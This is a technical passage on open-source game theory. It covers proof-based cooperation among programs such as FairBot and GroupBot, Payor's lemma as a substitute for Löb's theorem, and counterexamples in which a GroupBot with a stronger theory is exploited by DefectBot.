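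Time limits cause problems for both methods. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. BudgetBot can run out of time against an ε-grounded FairBot that would have cooperated.

Simulation also becomes much harder with a third player. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run leads to 2(1 − ε) further runs on average. With ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so the runs multiply and may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random sequence. Each program uses the sequence to decide in advance how many levels of simulation to allow, then passes a shortened version to the programs it runs, so each level is closer to stopping. With shared randomness, such programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach together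 and that give each player more than their threat point. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation without shared randomness cannot achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem.

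## Groups whose members use different proof systems, 2023

Adding a third program complicates proof search much less than it complicates simulation, because no program has to run the others. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch gave a rule by which three programs cooperate even though each searches for proofs in its own system. His argument uses a lemma by James Payor instead of Löb's theorem.

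Let T₁, T₂ and T₃ be the programs' theories, all of which extend PA, and write □₁X for "T₁ proves X", and so on. Let A₁, A₂ and A₃ be the sentences saying that program 1, 2 or 3 cooperates. Critch uses two abbreviations:

- E is A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃, "everyone cooperates".
- □_E X is □₁X ∧ □₂X ∧ □₃X, "all three theories prove X".

Program 1 cooperates if T₁ proves □_E E → E and defects otherwise. Programs 2 and 3 follow the same rule using T₂ and T₃. We can call a program that follows this rule GroupBot. Critch (2023) explains in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* that the sentence means the group is trustworthy, in that if it verifies that it will cooperate, then it does.

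### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma reads:

*If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.*

The proof takes six lines.

1. T ⊢ x → (□x → x). If x is true, then "if anything, then x" is true as well.
2. T ⊢ □x → □(□x → x). Apply the first two derivability conditions to line 1.
3. T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. T ⊢ □x → x. Combine lines 2 and 3.
5. T ⊢ □(□x → x). Apply the first derivability condition to line 4.
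6. T ⊢ x. Combine lines 5 and 3.

Anyone who already accepts Löb's theorem can stop at line 4 and apply it. Payor uses the assumption a second time instead.

The lemma applies to the group with PA as T, □_E as the box and E as x. The box □_E meets both conditions that the proof needs. First, if PA proves X, so do the three theories that extend it, and PA can check all three proofs. Second, if all three theories prove X and "if X then Y", they all prove Y.

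1. PA ⊢ □₁(□_E E → E) → A₁, and likewise for programs 2 and 3. This follows from their code.
2. PA ⊢ □_E(□_E E → E) → E. If all three searches succeed, everyone cooperates.
3. PA ⊢ E. Apply Payor's lemma.

Critch counts about 6 lines of logic in this proof, compared with about 18 in one that first proves Löb's theorem. His proof is shorter for someone starting from nothing, but Löb's theorem only has to be proved once.

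*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) measures the difference in another way, for two players who share one system. It uses possible worlds, where □X is true in a world if X is true in every world visible from it. To show that two programs cooperate, one assumes that a program defects, then traces the consequences from world to world until they contradict each other. The contradiction appears two worlds deep with Payor's rule and four worlds deep with FairBot's.

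### Cooperation without Löb's theorem, but not safety

Payor's proof uses neither the third derivability condition nor the diagonal lemma. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, meaning every logic of □ with the two rules used in lines 2 and 5. So GroupBots can cooperate using notions of provability for which Löb's theorem fails.

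For example, Feferman's description of PA's axioms, △, obeys the two rules that Payor's lemma requires. Two copies of a FairBot that uses △ are not guaranteed to cooperate, but two GroupBots that use it satisfy E ↔ △(△E → E), so PA proves E by Payor's lemma, and they cooperate. The same argument applies to any version of Rosser provability that satisfies the second derivability condition, so even a program that stops at the first proof or disproof could cooperate with its copies.

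Unfortunately, these GroupBots also cooperate with DefectBot. With DefectBot in the group, PA refutes E, so △E would imply △⊥. PA proves ¬△⊥, and therefore proves ¬△E. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so PA also proves △E → E. GroupBot then cooperates, because it searches only for a proof of that conditional.

With the ordinary box and a single consistent theory, Löb's theorem prevents this. If PA proved □E → E, it would also prove E, which it refutes. So the group can cooperate without Löb's theorem, but its members still rely on the theorem for protection against defectors.

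### The theory that all three have in common

□_E also expresses provability in a single theory, the intersection of T₁, T₂ and T₃, whose theorems are the sentences that all three prove. If the three theories are PA plus the axioms a, b and c respectively, their intersection is PA plus the single axiom "a or b or c". Any sentence that all three theories prove follows from this axiom by cases. Conversely, each theory can prove "a or b or c" from its own axiom, so all three prove everything that the intersection proves.

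For PA+1 and PA + ¬Con(PA), the new axiom would be "PA is consistent or PA is inconsistent", which is a tautology. Their intersection is therefore plain PA, although the two theories contradict each other.

If the theories add infinitely many axioms to PA, this recipe requires an infinitely long sentence. A commenter on Critch's post suggested using infinitely many axioms instead. For every choice of finitely many axioms from each theory, the intersection gets one axiom: either all those chosen from T₁ hold, or all those from T₂, or all those from T₃. This is enough because any proof uses only finitely many axioms.

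Another commenter objected that this lets one proof mix axioms from different theories. He argued that if the choices from T₂ and T₃ are both the tautology 0 = 0, the intersection contains every axiom of T₁. But for an axiom a of T₁, these choices put "a or 0 = 0" in the intersection, which is a tautology and doesn't imply a. He withdrew the objection. Critch's theorem also doesn't depend on listing axioms for □_E, because □_E obeys the two rules however many axioms the theories have.

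### How a stronger theory gets a member exploited

Critch presents his theorem as a way to build unexploitable programs. The programs are unexploitable if all the members use the same sound theory, since a GroupBot then cooperates only if that theory proves E. They can be exploitable if the members' theories differ. The following counterexample is not in his post.

In a group of two, Player 1 submits a GroupBot that uses PA+1 and expects a partner that uses PA, but Player 2 submits DefectBot instead.

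1. PA ⊢ ¬E. DefectBot defects, so not everyone cooperates.
2. PA ⊢ □_PA E → □_PA ⊥. PA can check the proof in line 1, so a proof of E would give it a contradiction.
3. PA+1 ⊢ ¬□_PA E. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent.
4. PA+1 ⊢ ¬□_E E. For □_E E to be true, both theories would have to prove E, and PA doesn't.
5. PA+1 ⊢ □_E E → E. The "if" part is false.

GroupBot finds the proof in line 5 and cooperates, so it gets 0 and DefectBot gets 3. FairBot over PA+1 would have defected, because PA+1 doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. A GroupBot that used PA and expected a partner with PA would also have defected, by Löb's theorem.

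Two GroupBots that use PA+1 and PA are therefore not a program equilibrium. They cooperate and get 2 each, but Player 2 can get 3 by switching to DefectBot.

The general rule covers groups of any size in which some other member halts and defects. In such a group, PA refutes E, so a theory proves E only if it is inconsistent, and PA can verify this for each member's theory. A GroupBot with a consistent theory therefore cooperates exactly when its own theory proves that *at least one* of the group's expected theories is consistent.

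The table applies the rule to groups of two, assuming that ZFC is consistent. In every row, DefectBot has taken the partner's place.

| GroupBot's theory | Theory it expects its partner to use | GroupBot's move | Move of a FairBot with GroupBot's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | D | D |
| PA | PA+1 | D | D |
| PA+1 | PA | C | D |
| ZFC | PA | C | D |
| PA+1 | PA + ¬Con(PA) | C | D |
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | PA+1 | D | D |

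In the last two rows, the GroupBot with true axioms is exploited and the one with a false axiom isn't. PA+1 proves that PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, whereas PA + ¬Con(PA) wrongly proves that both theories are inconsistent. So requiring each member to use a sound theory would not solve the problem.

In a larger group, one place reserved for PA is enough to make every member whose theory proves Con(PA) exploitable. But the theories can't all make their users exploitable in this way if at least one of them is consistent. If every theory proved that at least one of them was consistent, their intersection would prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. This may still not protect anyone, because the defector can take the place reserved for the safe theory, as it does in the example.

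### Programs that reason about their own cooperation

Payor's betrayal test for two players, A ↔ □(□A → B), has no such weakness. Here A is the program's own cooperation and B its opponent's. Commenters on Critch's post proved that nobody can exploit it if PA is sound:

1. PA ⊢ A → □A. If the program cooperates, PA can verify the proof it found.
2. PA ⊢ A → □(□A → B). This is the program's rule.
3. PA ⊢ A → □□A. Apply the third derivability condition to line 1.
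4. PA ⊢ A → □B. Combine lines 2 and 3.

When the program cooperates, PA proves that its opponent does too. Cooperating makes □A, the "if" part of the program's conditional, true, so the program can't benefit from that part being false. The "if" part of GroupBot's conditional is □_E E, which also depends on what the other members do.

In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), Payor extended his rule to three players who share one system. Each program cooperates if it proves "if there is a proof that I cooperate, the other two cooperate". The rule can also be adapted to three different theories by having program 1 search T₁ for a proof of □_E A₁ → (A₂ ∧ A₃), and likewise for the others. The three programs still cooperate:

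1. PA ⊢ (□_E A₁ ∧ □_E A₃) → A₂. If T₂ proves A₁ and A₃, it also proves program 2's conditional.
2. PA ⊢ □_E A₃ → A₁. If all three theories prove A₃, then T₁ can verify that they do. By line 1, it then proves □_E A₁ → A₂. Since it also proves A₃, it has program 1's conditional.
3. PA ⊢ □_E A₃ → A₂. Exchange programs 1 and 2 in the argument.
4. T₃ ⊢ □_E A₃ → (A₁ ∧ A₂). Combine lines 2 and 3. Program 3 finds this proof and cooperates.

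By symmetry, programs 1 and 2 cooperate as well. The argument uses the third derivability condition, in line 2, but not Löb's theorem.

This version is also as safe as FairBot. If program 1 cooperates, all three theories can verify its finished run, and T₁ can prove that they can, so T₁ proves □_E A₁. From this and the conditional, T₁ proves that the other two programs cooperate. With this rule, the GroupBot with PA+1 would have defected against DefectBot.

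Payor also described a group with a leader, which is a separate program. The leader activates if it proves "if there is a proof that I activate, everyone cooperates", and each member cooperates if it proves that the leader activates. This works even when the members use different theories, and it requires very little logic. PA proves the leader's conditional from the members' code, so the leader activates, and every member's theory can prove that it did.

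The drawback is that members now depend on the leader's theory as well as their own. If the leader's theory is inconsistent, the leader activates even when DefectBot is in the group. The other members correctly prove that the leader activated, and they cooperate. Payor warned that groups with a leader can be manipulated if the verification is unreliable, and he didn't prefer them outright to groups in which all members do their own checking.

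### The plain rule, with three theories

A simpler rule is to cooperate if one's own theory proves that all the others cooperate. Critch notes that this works too, but that the proof involves more nesting, because each program reasons about how the others reason about one another. With Löb's theorem, however, the shared core argument for two players extends to any number, with PA as the core. A PA proof of E would give each program's theory a proof that the others cooperate, so PA proves □_PA E → E, and therefore E. The rule also requires less knowledge of the group than GroupBot does, because a program names only its own theory, while a GroupBot has to name every member's theory to state □_E E. A program that follows the rule is exactly as safe as a FairBot with the same theory, whatever theories the others use.

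Members of a group can also follow different rules, whether the plain rule, GroupBot's, or Payor's adapted to several theories. If PA proves E, a program following any of these rules finds the proof it is looking for. PA therefore proves □_PA E → E, and everyone cooperates. A GroupBot that is wrong about a partner's theory also cooperates, because the argument works whatever theories its □_E refers to, but the mistake can affect how it treats a defector.

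*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) calls cooperation based on Löb's theorem very fragile, because a small difference in the strength of the participants' proof systems can decide whether it succeeds. This is true of PrudentBot, which may reject a partner whose theory is too strong for it to check, but not of FairBot or the plain rule, which need only a shared core. The post is mainly about reasoners who assign probabilities. According to the post, Payor's lemma should generalise to them better than Löb's theorem. Among programs that search for proofs in different theories, only GroupBot's safety depends on the theories' relative strength.

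### Groups with limited budgets

Payor's lemma might still be useful when proofs have to be short. In reply to a reader, Critch conjectured a version for proofs of limited length, but he hadn't yet done the calculations.

The six lines adapt easily if all the programs use one theory, S. Suppose each GroupBot cooperates if it finds a proof of □_s E → E that is at most L symbols long, where s is somewhat smaller than L. Adding a little text to a proof of E with up to s symbols turns it into a proof of □_s E → E that fits within L. S can therefore prove □_s E → E from the programs' code, and the length of this proof grows only with the number of digits in s and L, so for large L the programs find it and cooperate. The argument never needs a proof that some long text is a valid proof, which is the step that takes many symbols in Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem.

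But with a limit on proof length, GroupBot may again cooperate with DefectBot, even though everyone uses the same theory. If DefectBot is in the group, a proof of E with up to s symbols would yield a contradiction only slightly longer. Pudlák describes results showing that theories such as PA can rule out contradictions up to that length with a proof polynomial in s. If L is large enough for that proof, GroupBot proves that E has no short proof, which makes □_s E → E true, and cooperates with DefectBot. To prevent this, L has to stay below the length of the shortest such consistency proof, but it also has to exceed s for the cooperation argument to work. The lower bounds that Pudlák reports are too weak to show that any L meets both requirements.
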